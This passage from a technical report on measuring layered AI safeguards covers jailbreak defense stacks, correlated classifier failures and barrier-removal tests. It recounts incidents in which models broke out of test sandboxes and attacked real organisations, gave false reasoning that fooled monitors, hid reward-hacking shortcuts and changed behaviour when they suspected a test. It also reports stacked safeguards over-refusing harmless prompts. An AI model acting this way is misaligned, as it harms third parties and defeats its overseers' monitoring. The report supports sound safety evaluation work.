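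Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, studied combinations of defenses using 19 attacks and 15 defenses. Their strongest combination reduced the success of five representative attacks by 97 percent on average. They chose those five based on their success against models without added defenses, and they acknowledge that this could leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses. The result helps a developer choose among combinations, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on an adaptive tester's success.

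Even against these attacks, the defenses seem to have overlapped somewhat. One of the recommended combinations screens requests with one pair of guard models and answers with another. Used alone, the pairs reduced attack success by 82.3 and 83.7 percent. If they had failed independently, about 3 percent of the original successes would have remained, but 5.4 percent remained when Luo and Han ran both together. The comparison is rough because all these figures are averages over several attacks.

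A change by the developer can also make the figure obsolete. If a product team switches off the first barrier to shorten response times, the effect is the same as if an attacker had defeated it. The invented stacks compared earlier had the same end-to-end result, but losing the first barrier could raise the joint miss rate tenfold or a thousandfold, depending on the stack.

### Attacks that get partway

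In an end-to-end test, an attack that fails at the first barrier counts the same as one that fails at the last. Suppose that in March all 1,000 test attacks fail at the input classifier. In June, 400 of the 1,000 get past the input classifier and refusal training before the output classifier stops them. The attack success rate is 0 percent in both months, but in June 400 attacks would have succeeded without the output classifier.

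Studies of AI agents have started to record how far each attack gets. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) follows emails that carry hidden instructions for an AI assistant. In almost half of the submissions, the assistant retrieved the email but a defense detected it. Other emails got further without completing the harmful action, which a single yes-or-no result would not show.

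*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) scores attacks on an agent's memory twice, once for whether the agent saved the planted information and once for whether it later sent data to the attacker. If a defense lowers only the second score, the planted information is still in memory and could cause harm once the defense changes.

*Harness Matters* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, calculates the share of attacks each stage stopped out of those that got past the earlier stages. It leaves out attacks that failed only because the agent wasn't capable of doing the task. In the June example, the first two barriers together stopped 600 of 1,000 attacks, or 60 percent, and the output classifier stopped all 400 that remained. These rates don't replace single-barrier tests, because later barriers are tested only on attacks that earlier ones let through. But calculating them takes little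 extra work, since the tester only has to record where each attack stopped.

One case shows why testers should record partial successes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first the testers thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If the testers had stopped before finding this combination and recorded only whether a complete attack worked, they would have reported no successful attack.

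### Three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together

A developer who tries to avoid these problems by testing each barrier alone and calculating the stack's performance from the results can also be misled. The best evidence so far is Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of seven safeguards. They mainly attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, but also Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. For each safeguard and each of 100 harmful behaviors (things a user might ask the model to do), an automated search looked for a prompt that would get a harmful answer. They ran each search three times from different random starting points, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

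Their main contribution is to separate three quantities that people often treat as one:

- Whether the same behaviors are vulnerable. The attacker writes a new prompt for each safeguard, and the tester checks whether both safeguards fail on the same behavior.
- Whether the safeguards miss the same input. Both judge the identical prompt, as in the tables of shared cases.
- Whether an attacker can defeat the assembled stack. The attacker works against all the safeguards at once.

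Two safeguards can both be vulnerable on the same behavior without there being any single input that gets past both, so testers shouldn't combine results from separate attacks. Testers can't calculate any of the three quantities from the other two.

On the first quantity, attacks on two different safeguards overlapped about as much as two attacks on no safeguard. Pairs of the six weaker safeguards had the average φ of 0.59 given earlier. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search repeatedly with no safeguard present, and the average correlation between two runs' successes across behaviors was 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded this average by more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 range of the three estimates behind it. The safeguards don't fail independently, but this result gives no reason to think that any particular pair has a shared weakness specific to that pair.

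To measure the second quantity, they gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts. Four of the seven had almost no effect, blocking 0, 0, 7 and 30 prompts and passing on the model's own answer to the rest. The guard model, which classifies requests and answers by their meaning, blocked 786.

### Good scores for weak safeguards

One of the four inert safeguards was a probe that had done well on its own, blocking 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording. It blocked none of the prompts that the search had adapted to evade it. Another, a filter for improbable text, blocked every prompt that contained a particular known attack string and none of the fluent prompts. Without changing the filter's threshold, a developer could have reported a miss rate of zero or 100 percent, depending on the test set.

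On Llama-2, the probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, or 64 percent, but almost none of those would have produced a harmful answer without the probe. Without a run in which no safeguard is active, a tester can easily credit a barrier with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

Changing the kind of attack could reverse the ranking of safeguards. In a second series of tests on Vicuna, an AI model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The table shows how often each attack got a harmful answer.

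| Safeguard | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |

The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, which probably explains why it usually did worse, but it did much better against the guard model. It succeeded 22 percent of the time with no safeguard, so the guard model removed little of the risk from this attack. A developer who used only the first attack would have kept the guard model and dropped the standing instruction, while one who used only the second would have had reason to do the opposite.

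### The stack and the sum of its parts

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards together on Vicuna, they got through on 2.3 percent of the behaviors. The guard model alone let through 3 percent, and the difference is too small to show that the other six helped. They therefore also tested the six without the guard model, which made failures common enough to measure.

They predicted the stack's failure rate by calculating the share of behaviors on which all six safeguards had failed when tested separately. The prediction was 47 percent, but the assembled stack failed on 57 percent. The best single safeguard had failed on 65 percent, so the stack improved on it by about 7 points instead of the predicted 17 or so. On Llama-2, the predicted failure rate was 1.3 percent and the measured rate was 6.3 percent.

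Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search is probably an important cause too. A search can fail on a behavior even though another try would have succeeded. The prediction counts a behavior only if all six separate searches succeeded, so bad luck in any one of them lowers it. The attack on the assembled stack needs only one successful search. With no safeguard present, a single search succeeded on 74 percent of behaviors. If the results of two such searches had a correlation of 0.620, both would succeed on only about 67 percent, although there are no safeguards to interact.

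One pair in the study supports this explanation. The filter for improbable text and a check for unusual tokens almost never blocked anything, so they could rarely interact. Yet the pair's predicted rate was 65 percent and its measured rate was 72 percent, the same seven-point gap.

In every Vicuna comparison with enough failures to judge, the calculation made the stack look safer than it was, whatever the cause. Counting how often the barriers miss the same prompts avoids the problem of luck, because nobody searches for prompts that beat each barrier separately. But those prompts may still be easier to stop than prompts written to defeat the whole stack.

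### False refusals in a stack

False refusals give clearer evidence that safeguards interact, because measuring them involves no search. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna with 100 harmless prompts, first individually and then together. Sixty prompts were refused by at least one safeguard working alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused individually. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused all but two.

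Some of the safeguards change what the model does instead of just allowing or blocking a request. The standing instruction makes the model more likely to refuse, and the voting safeguard has it answer several slightly altered copies of the prompt. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Tests of a single barrier can't detect this combined effect, however many prompts they use.

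Overlap between barriers weakens protection, but it also reduces the total number of false refusals. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently of one another, the separate tests imply that together they would have refused 81 percent instead of 60. Before adding a barrier, the developer should therefore count how many attacks and how many harmless requests it blocks that the existing barriers let through.

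Thresholds also carry over poorly from one set of prompts to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the probe to block about 1 percent of a collection of general instructions. At the same setting, it blocked 26 percent of the harmless prompts in their main test set.

Stacks can be less restrictive than this. On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combinations Luo and Han recommend refused 1.2 to 8 percent of 250 harmless prompts. Luo and Han used different prompts and safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

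A system can also have a low harm figure because it has stopped doing part of its job. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested several combinations of rules for AI agents. One combination allowed no harm in 36 attacks, but completed only 12 of 24 harmless tasks. All 12 tasks that needed a network failed, and all 12 local ones succeeded. Another combination completed all 24 tasks and allowed harm in two of 36 attacks. Someone who saw only the harm figures would choose the first combination without knowing that it can't do tasks that need a network.

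### Which claim each test can support

A developer should choose the test according to the claim in the safety case.

| Test | Claim it can support | Claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier alone | This barrier misses a stated share of these cases | How much it adds to the stack |
| All barriers on the same cases | These barriers together miss a stated share of these cases | How they do against attacks aimed at the whole stack |
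| End-to-end, ordinary attacks | The stack stops these known attacks at a stated rate | Whether it stops attackers who adapt |
| End-to-end, adaptive testers | Testers with stated skills and time succeeded at a stated rate | Which barriers did the work |

An end-to-end test with adaptive testers is the best evidence that a certain kind of attacker is unlikely to get harmful help from the product as it runs today. It covers interactions that nobody predicted and doesn't require assuming that the barriers are independent. Small samples limit what it can show, as they do in a test of a single barrier.

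An ordinary end-to-end test can't support a claim of defense in depth, because the claim is about what happens when a barrier fails and the test runs with all the barriers working. A developer who claims that several safeguards would have to fail before harm occurs needs evidence about each safeguard and about how the others perform without it. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends testing both the individual layers and the whole system, against attackers who understand its structure.

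The two kinds of test also find different faults. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards both ways. With selected safeguards disabled by OpenAI, the testers could examine individual components, and found attacks that worked broadly against the monitoring systems. End-to-end tests found configuration faults that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A better classifier wouldn't have helped with those faults, because the content never reached it.

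OpenAI had also switched off account bans for these tests. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the remaining safeguards, and developing an attack set off many warnings. OpenAI concludes that monitoring would probably have got a real attacker banned. That inference is reasonable, but the tests didn't measure the effect of bans, which would need a separate test.

### Taking out one barrier at a time

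A barrier-removal test connects the results for single barriers with the result for the stack. The tester takes one barrier out of the assembled stack, repeats the test and compares the two joint miss rates:

contribution of a barrier = joint miss rate without it − joint miss rate with it.

The seven-safeguard study includes such a test. Removing the guard model raised the rate from 2.3 to 57 percent, so the guard contributed about 55 points under that attack. Removing the other six safeguards raised the rate only to 3 percent. A reviewer can see from these results that the stack relied on one barrier, which the 2.3 percent alone didn't show.

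Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a new search against the stack without the guard. Prompts written for the full stack may be poorly suited to the smaller one, so a tester who only replays them may underestimate the removed barrier's contribution. Replaying them is still a reasonable first step for barriers that simply block or allow, because the tester can calculate the result from the table of verdicts without running anything again.

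Removing barriers one at a time can also make useful barriers look worthless. Suppose two classifiers catch the same attacks. Removing either one changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing, although removing both would let all those attacks through. The tester should therefore also run each barrier on its own, and remove as a group any barriers that might share a weakness. The number of combinations grows from eight with three barriers to 128 with seven, so for larger stacks the dependency table can help the tester decide which groups to remove.

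The effect of removing a barrier also depends on what the software does with the cases that barrier would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tried several options with the borderline classifier in BARBICAN and counted how many of the gateway's 25,000 decisions changed.

| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with its cases passed on as allowed | 674 |
| Off, with its cases left unresolved | 135 |
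| Off, with the gateway's normal fallback | 12 |
| On, but always answers "attack" | 12 |
| On, but always answers "harmless" | 140 |

In the first row, 673 of the 674 changes were attacks that the gateway no longer blocked. Most of the credit for stopping them belongs to the rule that blocks unresolved cases, because this way of switching off the classifier also switched off the rule. A conventional report would credit the classifier. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reviewed 19 published layered defenses, including 16 for which researchers measured contributions by removing or isolating components. Only one of the 19 comes with a clear statement of what happens to the cases that the removed component would have received.

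Their solution is to keep the barrier connected but fix its verdict, first to "attack" and then to "harmless". The rest of the system works as usual, and the two runs show the maximum number of decisions that the barrier's answers could change. In BARBICAN this was 152 (12 plus 140). Putting a much stronger classifier in the same position changed only 16 decisions, while putting it in an earlier stage, where it helped decide which prompts were borderline, changed 1,015.

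The second classifier had much more influence in a stack with different connections, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated using publicly available classifiers. About half of the borderline prompts in that stack were attacks, and the second classifier got 519 more decisions right than the better of the two fixed answers. So a barrier late in a sequence can be useful if it receives cases it can tell apart and its verdicts can affect the outcome.

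A report on a barrier-removal test should therefore state what happened to the removed barrier's cases, what share of them were attacks, and how many the barrier's verdict could release. It should also include the two runs with fixed verdicts. These runs are easy to repeat after each software change, and in BARBICAN they would have shown that the classifier's answers had almost stopped affecting the outcome.

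### What carries over from small, old models

The numbers from the seven-safeguard study shouldn't go into a safety case for a frontier model. Vicuna and Llama-2 are small models from 2023, the attacks were single prompts, and the guard model had only 8 billion parameters. The labels were also uncertain. One of the researchers checked 80 answers on which the automated grader had been unanimous and agreed with it on 63. That agreement is high enough to tell 3 percent from 74 percent, but differences of a few points are doubtful.

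Even switching from Vicuna to Llama-2 changed several results. Of the 800 prompts given to both models, the check for unusual tokens blocked 7 on Vicuna and 295 on Llama-2. With all seven safeguards on Llama-2, none of 300 attack attempts succeeded, but the system also refused every harmless prompt. Llama-2 alone refused half of the harmless prompts in the main set.

Findings about how a system fits together seem more likely to carry over to new systems. A classifier whose verdict can't change the outcome is useless however capable the models are, and two safeguards that alter the same prompt can still interact. McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, so attacks on individual parts can work against frontier stacks too. Both models date from 2025, so this doesn't show how well current stacks would do.

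Better safeguards make all of this harder to measure. In trial runs by Luo and Han, attacks on the strongest commercial models almost never succeeded, leaving too few successes to compare defenses. Alotaibi and Ahmed call measurement against effective safeguards an open problem. A developer can partly avoid this problem by testing the stack around a helpful-only model, as in single-barrier tests. This would show which classifiers overlap and which do nothing, but the developer would still have to measure the joint miss rate on the released model.

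## Causes that weaken alignment training, containment and monitoring together

The stacks of barriers tested so far stood between a person and a model's answers. When barriers are meant to prevent harm from the model's own actions, the model can notice them. It may read in its instructions that it is working in a sandbox, or infer from an artificial-looking task that it is being tested. These conclusions can then affect how well alignment training, containment and monitoring work, and how well they score in tests. Much of the evidence on this comes from incidents that developers disclosed in 2026.

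### What OpenAI asks for during training

OpenAI divides its September 2026 guidelines for training runs into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The technical part covers the same three barriers, and 卜 describes what the company wants for each:

- For alignment training, people and automated tools review the training data, and staff adjust the graders that score the model's work. AI agents find and repair tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. Developers also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior in response.
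- For containment, the developer protects both the sandboxes and the research computers underneath them, and red-teams them continuously. It keeps tamper-proof records of what agents did, so that investigators can go back to them.
- For monitoring, the system must catch nearly all misbehavior of known kinds. Priority alerts have a deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

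The automatic pause covers alerts that nobody reads. It does nothing if the monitor raises no alert or if an engineer wrongly dismisses one. Under the rules for counting barriers, it is therefore part of monitoring, not a fourth barrier.

People also check the safety case itself. After the training team writes it, someone else looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, and the team has to reply. 卜's wording leaves open whether this person is a colleague or a member of another team. This matters because a colleague who helped choose the tests probably shares the assumptions behind them.

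The leaders who can veto the run include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They all read the same document, so their vetoes are not fully independent checks. If the document's test results are too optimistic, none of these leaders has an obvious reason to object.

A good dissent could correct this, provided its author has the raw data and feels free to criticize. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, write that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but a reviewer can check how often a dissent has changed or stopped a training run.

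OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models' work, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This guideline addresses a common cause of failure. If a misaligned model had graded the next model's training and labeled the examples for its monitor, alignment training and monitoring could both inherit the same fault. A dependency table that lists only current components would not show this shared source.

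### Which barriers matter at each stage

In November, OpenAI described its safeguards for a model from training to public release. The company now counts four layers because it lists blocking safeguards, such as classifiers that judge requests and actions, separately from alignment, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) details how the company relies on different layers at different stages.

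| Stage | Where the model works | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Containment, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | Products for the public | Alignment, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

The move from research to internal deployment is critical for a safety case. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research. In internal deployment, however, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so containment provides much less protection.

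Before relaxing that barrier, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far observers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The decision to relax one barrier therefore depends on tests of two others, and a model that recognized the tests might pass both.

Some of OpenAI's design choices reduce dependence between barriers. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the control fails, the output of frontier models stops too, the kind of safe failure the Los Alamos guidance recommends.

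An incident at OpenAI also suggests that one barrier can work after another has failed. On September 20, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. One detection doesn't show how often monitoring succeeds, and the response would have come too late to prevent a harm that takes an hour.

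### A false statement about the test environment

Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. It disclosed a fourth in September. In all four, the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment online. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect released products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this omission as intentional because the evaluations were meant to measure what the models could do.

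At first Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In its September assessment, it judged the models more harshly, especially Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system. Editing transcripts to make it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

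Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught this kind of behavior reliably, and the classifiers from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers that screen autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Separate offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

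Anthropic found that a false claim in the model's reasoning misled a monitor in one case. That the barriers depend on each other is an inference beyond this finding. In a hacking exercise inside a working sandbox, testers want the model to attack and its attacks harm nobody, so its restraint matters only if containment fails. But the statement that nothing outside was real remained in the instructions after it had stopped being true, so it undermined the model's restraint when that was the next barrier. The model's version of the same claim then weakened the offline monitor.

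Testing the model in an intact sandbox would not have exposed this link. To expose it, the developer has to deliberately misconfigure an environment inside a second layer of containment, then record for every run whether the model acts harmfully and whether each monitor detects it. Anthropic has since built simulated replications of this kind. In one of them, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved this way roughly 30 percent of the time.

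A safety case also needs the monitor's miss rate on those harmful runs, calculated separately for runs in which the model describes the environment as simulated. If the monitor missed half of these but only 5 percent of the other harmful runs, the link would be obvious. Three incidents are far too few for this comparison, and all three came from one evaluation partner's environments. Even a classifier that catches all three could have a true miss rate as high as 63 percent.

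Another incident suggests that the problem isn't confined to one test or company. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people's software during an evaluation at UK AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They got similar results with other companies' models and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a monitor from another company would be immune, although the results are about the models that attacked, not about monitors.

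### When the test itself removes barriers

The incident Autio discusses, which OpenAI calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, also began in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that got around their isolation were running with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target the company.

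To measure dangerous capabilities, testers at Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenAI weakened or removed safeguards and gave the model a task that involved attacking something. The purpose of the test had therefore affected several barriers before the model did anything. A safety case for the released product doesn't cover these tests, because the product has a different set of barriers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

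Misjudging a run's risk can also weaken containment and monitoring together. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. If staff use the same risk judgment to decide how strictly to isolate a run, any run whose risk they underestimate will have both weak containment and little monitoring. OpenAI hasn't presented this as the cause of the incident, but the possibility is a reason to check how the company made both decisions.

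Checking for shared gaps takes little effort compared with red-teaming. The developer lists every type of run, marks which barriers were active, and counts the runs in which two or more were missing. Suppose monitoring and strict isolation each cover 90 percent of runs. About 1 percent of runs would lack both if the gaps were unrelated, but 10 percent would if the same runs lacked both.

By August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and evaluation with tools on models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. That is enough for a research team to want exemptions, so a reviewer should ask whether exempt runs also get weaker isolation.

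### How a training penalty could hide shortcuts

A mistake in training can affect alignment and monitoring together. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wrote in its November document that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it means to cheat. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task properly, and accidentally applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of to stop taking them. In an invented example, the model takes shortcuts in 200 of 1,000 tasks both before and after the penalty, but the number of those tasks in which it mentions the shortcut falls from 180 to 80.

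To a developer who judged alignment by reading the model's reasoning, shortcuts would appear to fall by more than half. A monitor that caught only the shortcuts the model admitted would miss 60 percent of them, up from 10 percent. The same training error would make alignment look better while weakening monitoring, and the developer might even rely less on monitoring because of the better alignment score. A monitor that also examined the model's actions would probably miss fewer shortcuts.

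To expose the link, the developer needs to count shortcuts without relying on the model's reasoning, for instance by having people inspect the finished work. Repeating that count on the same tasks after each change to training would show whether shortcuts had become rarer or only less visible. The developer should also have the monitor judge each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once with the actions alone. If the reasoning stops helping the monitor, training has probably changed what the model writes.

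Avoiding penalties on written reasoning removes one possible cause of lower monitorability, but there may be others. Korbak and colleagues mention that Korbak looked for the root cause of a drop in the monitorability of written reasoning in OpenAI's Astra-class models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A monitor's miss rate therefore applies only to the versions of the agent and monitor tested, and a new version of either can make it obsolete.

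### Models that suspect a test

The broadest common cause is probably a model's awareness that someone may be testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in UK government tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

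A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested doesn't necessarily act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated behavior audit, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness affected a choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the results reveal little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

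This objection is a good one, because a model's belief that it is being tested could make its behavior better or worse. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, while one that concludes the targets in a hacking exercise are simulated may behave worse. Developers therefore can't correct a test result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

The same uncertainty affects claims of progress. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation. Anthropic is also cautious about its replications, in which Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating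 such actions as important evidence of misalignment anyway. A safety case should follow that advice, because Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated before it attacked real systems.

UK AISI's 96 percent figure matters for several barriers because developers often rely on a model's cooperation to test them, though it doesn't measure how any barrier performs. A model that behaves better in alignment tests than it otherwise would makes training look more successful. OpenAI tests its isolation by having groups of its strongest models try to break through it, and a model that held back would make the isolation look stronger. When testers ask a model to attempt a hidden task, a halfhearted attempt would make the monitor look more accurate if that attempt were easier to detect.

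These errors multiply when a developer combines the results. Suppose tests show that a model attempts harm in 1 percent of tasks, that containment fails in 10 percent of attempts, and that monitoring misses 10 percent of the attempts that escape containment. Multiplying these rates gives one harmful outcome in 10,000 tasks. If the model's awareness of the tests has made each measured rate half the true one, the true figure is eight in 10,000. This can happen even when the barriers share no components, as long as they are tested by the same method.

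A model's awareness of monitoring can also affect the barriers outside of tests. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that UK AISI found models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are monitored. If a model misbehaves mainly when it thinks it is unmonitored, alignment failures will tend to coincide with gaps in monitoring.

To measure the effect, testers can give the model matched tasks that differ only in their signs of being a test, and run every barrier on both versions. OpenAI already replays records of employees' coding work to see how a model tends to behave, and such records should look less artificial than tasks that testers invent. Testers would need about 2,300 tasks in each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 1 to 2 percent. They should also check the model's reasoning and internal activity to confirm that it was less suspicious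 in the version with fewer signs of a test. If the model suspects a test in 96 percent of one set and 94 percent of the other, finding no difference in its behavior is very weak evidence that suspicion has no effect.

### Why random test cases miss these links

Random test cases worked reasonably well for classifiers because the cause of a shared failure is often in the case itself, such as unusual wording, and a large enough sample will include some cases like that. But a misconfigured network or a training mistake affects every case in one environment or every case that one model handles, so a tester could draw a million cases and never sample the cause.

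Suppose three barriers each miss 1 percent of cases, independently, when set up correctly, but one environment in a thousand has a fault that disables all three. A developer runs 100,000 cases in a single environment without the fault and, as is likely, finds no joint misses. If the developer treats the cases as independent draws, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is 0.003 percent. The true rate across environments is about 0.1 percent, more than 30 times higher.

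For this kind of fault, the sample size is the number of environments, which is one in the example. The developer would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen environments and find no faults to bring the upper limit on the share of environments with a fault down to 0.1 percent.

Such cases can be rare in real records. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, and it found no others of similar severity in a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. A random sample of one million transcripts would have had about a 1.4 percent chance of including any of the seven runs. For a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have had to sample nearly 170 million. Dividing seven by 481 million wouldn't give a miss rate for the barriers, because the first stage of the scan found possible signs of internet access in only about 2 percent of the transcripts.

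A model's awareness of being tested is even harder to sample. If the model suspects a test in nearly every case, adding more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias caused by that suspicion.

A developer can get further by splitting the joint miss rate into two parts:

joint miss rate = P(cause) × P(all miss, given the cause) + P(no cause) × P(all miss, given no cause).

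Ordinary testing mostly estimates the last term. To estimate the second term, the developer deliberately creates the common cause and runs all the barriers, as with the misconfigured environment. The developer has to estimate how often the cause occurs from other records, such as audits of network settings or a log of changes to training. In the example above, the common cause accounts for about 99.9 percent of all joint misses, so the developer would learn far more from testing a hundred environments with the fault than from testing another 100,000 ordinary cases.

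This works only for causes that somebody has thought of. Anthropic admits it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It expects other gaps remain. OpenAI paused internal use of a model whose individual steps could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. It now builds evaluations from its own incidents and monitors whole sequences of actions instead of judging each one alone.

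Evaluations based on past incidents may become less useful as the incidents become well known. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could study it. If later models are trained on it, they may recognize a test that closely copies it, so developers will need to vary the test's details while keeping the incident's underlying cause.

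## Combining the measurements into a risk estimate

By this stage a developer has a miss rate for each barrier and some evidence about shared failures, but a decision-maker wants to know how much harm to expect. To estimate that, the developer combines these measurements into a joint miss rate, then uses that rate to calculate expected harm.

Suppose a company relies on refusal training, an output classifier and account monitoring to keep novices from getting a dangerous biological procedure. Each test case is one session in which a tester opens an account and tries to get the whole procedure. Testers run a separate set of 200 cases against each barrier, with all three sets drawn from the same population.

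| Barrier | Misses in 200 cases | Observed miss rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
| Output classifier | 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Account monitoring | 40 | 20% | 25.2% |

### The independent value and the upper bound

If the barriers fail independently, the joint miss rate is the product of the observed rates, 0.06 × 0.025 × 0.20, or 3 in 10,000. The upper bound is the miss rate of the best barrier, the classifier, which is 2.5 percent, or 250 in 10,000. The joint miss rate reaches this bound if the other two barriers also miss every case the classifier misses.

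Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, call this extreme "perfect dependence". They complain that risk analysts often ignore dependence, sometimes only because they have no data on it, and recommend calculating bounds instead. In the example, the individual tests show only that the joint miss rate is between zero and 250 in 10,000, and the figure of 3 comes from an untested assumption.

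Both figures also use the observed rates without allowing for their uncertainty. Using the upper limits from the table, which follow the exact method in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, raises the value assuming independence from 3 to about 12 in 10,000 and the upper bound from 250 to about 520 in 10,000. The value assuming independence rises proportionally more because multiplying the rates compounds the uncertainty of all three tests.

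The bound of 12 in 10,000 is not quite a 95 percent limit, even if the barriers are independent. Each of the three limits has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low, so we can be only 85 percent confident that all three hold. Using a 98.3 percent limit for each barrier guarantees 95 percent overall and raises the product to about 17 in 10,000. The bound of 520 avoids this problem if the developer decided before testing to base it on the classifier.

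### Adding a common cause

Reliability engineers describe cases between these extremes with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses it for redundant equipment such as a pair of sensors. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, sets out the calculation for two barriers. For three it becomes

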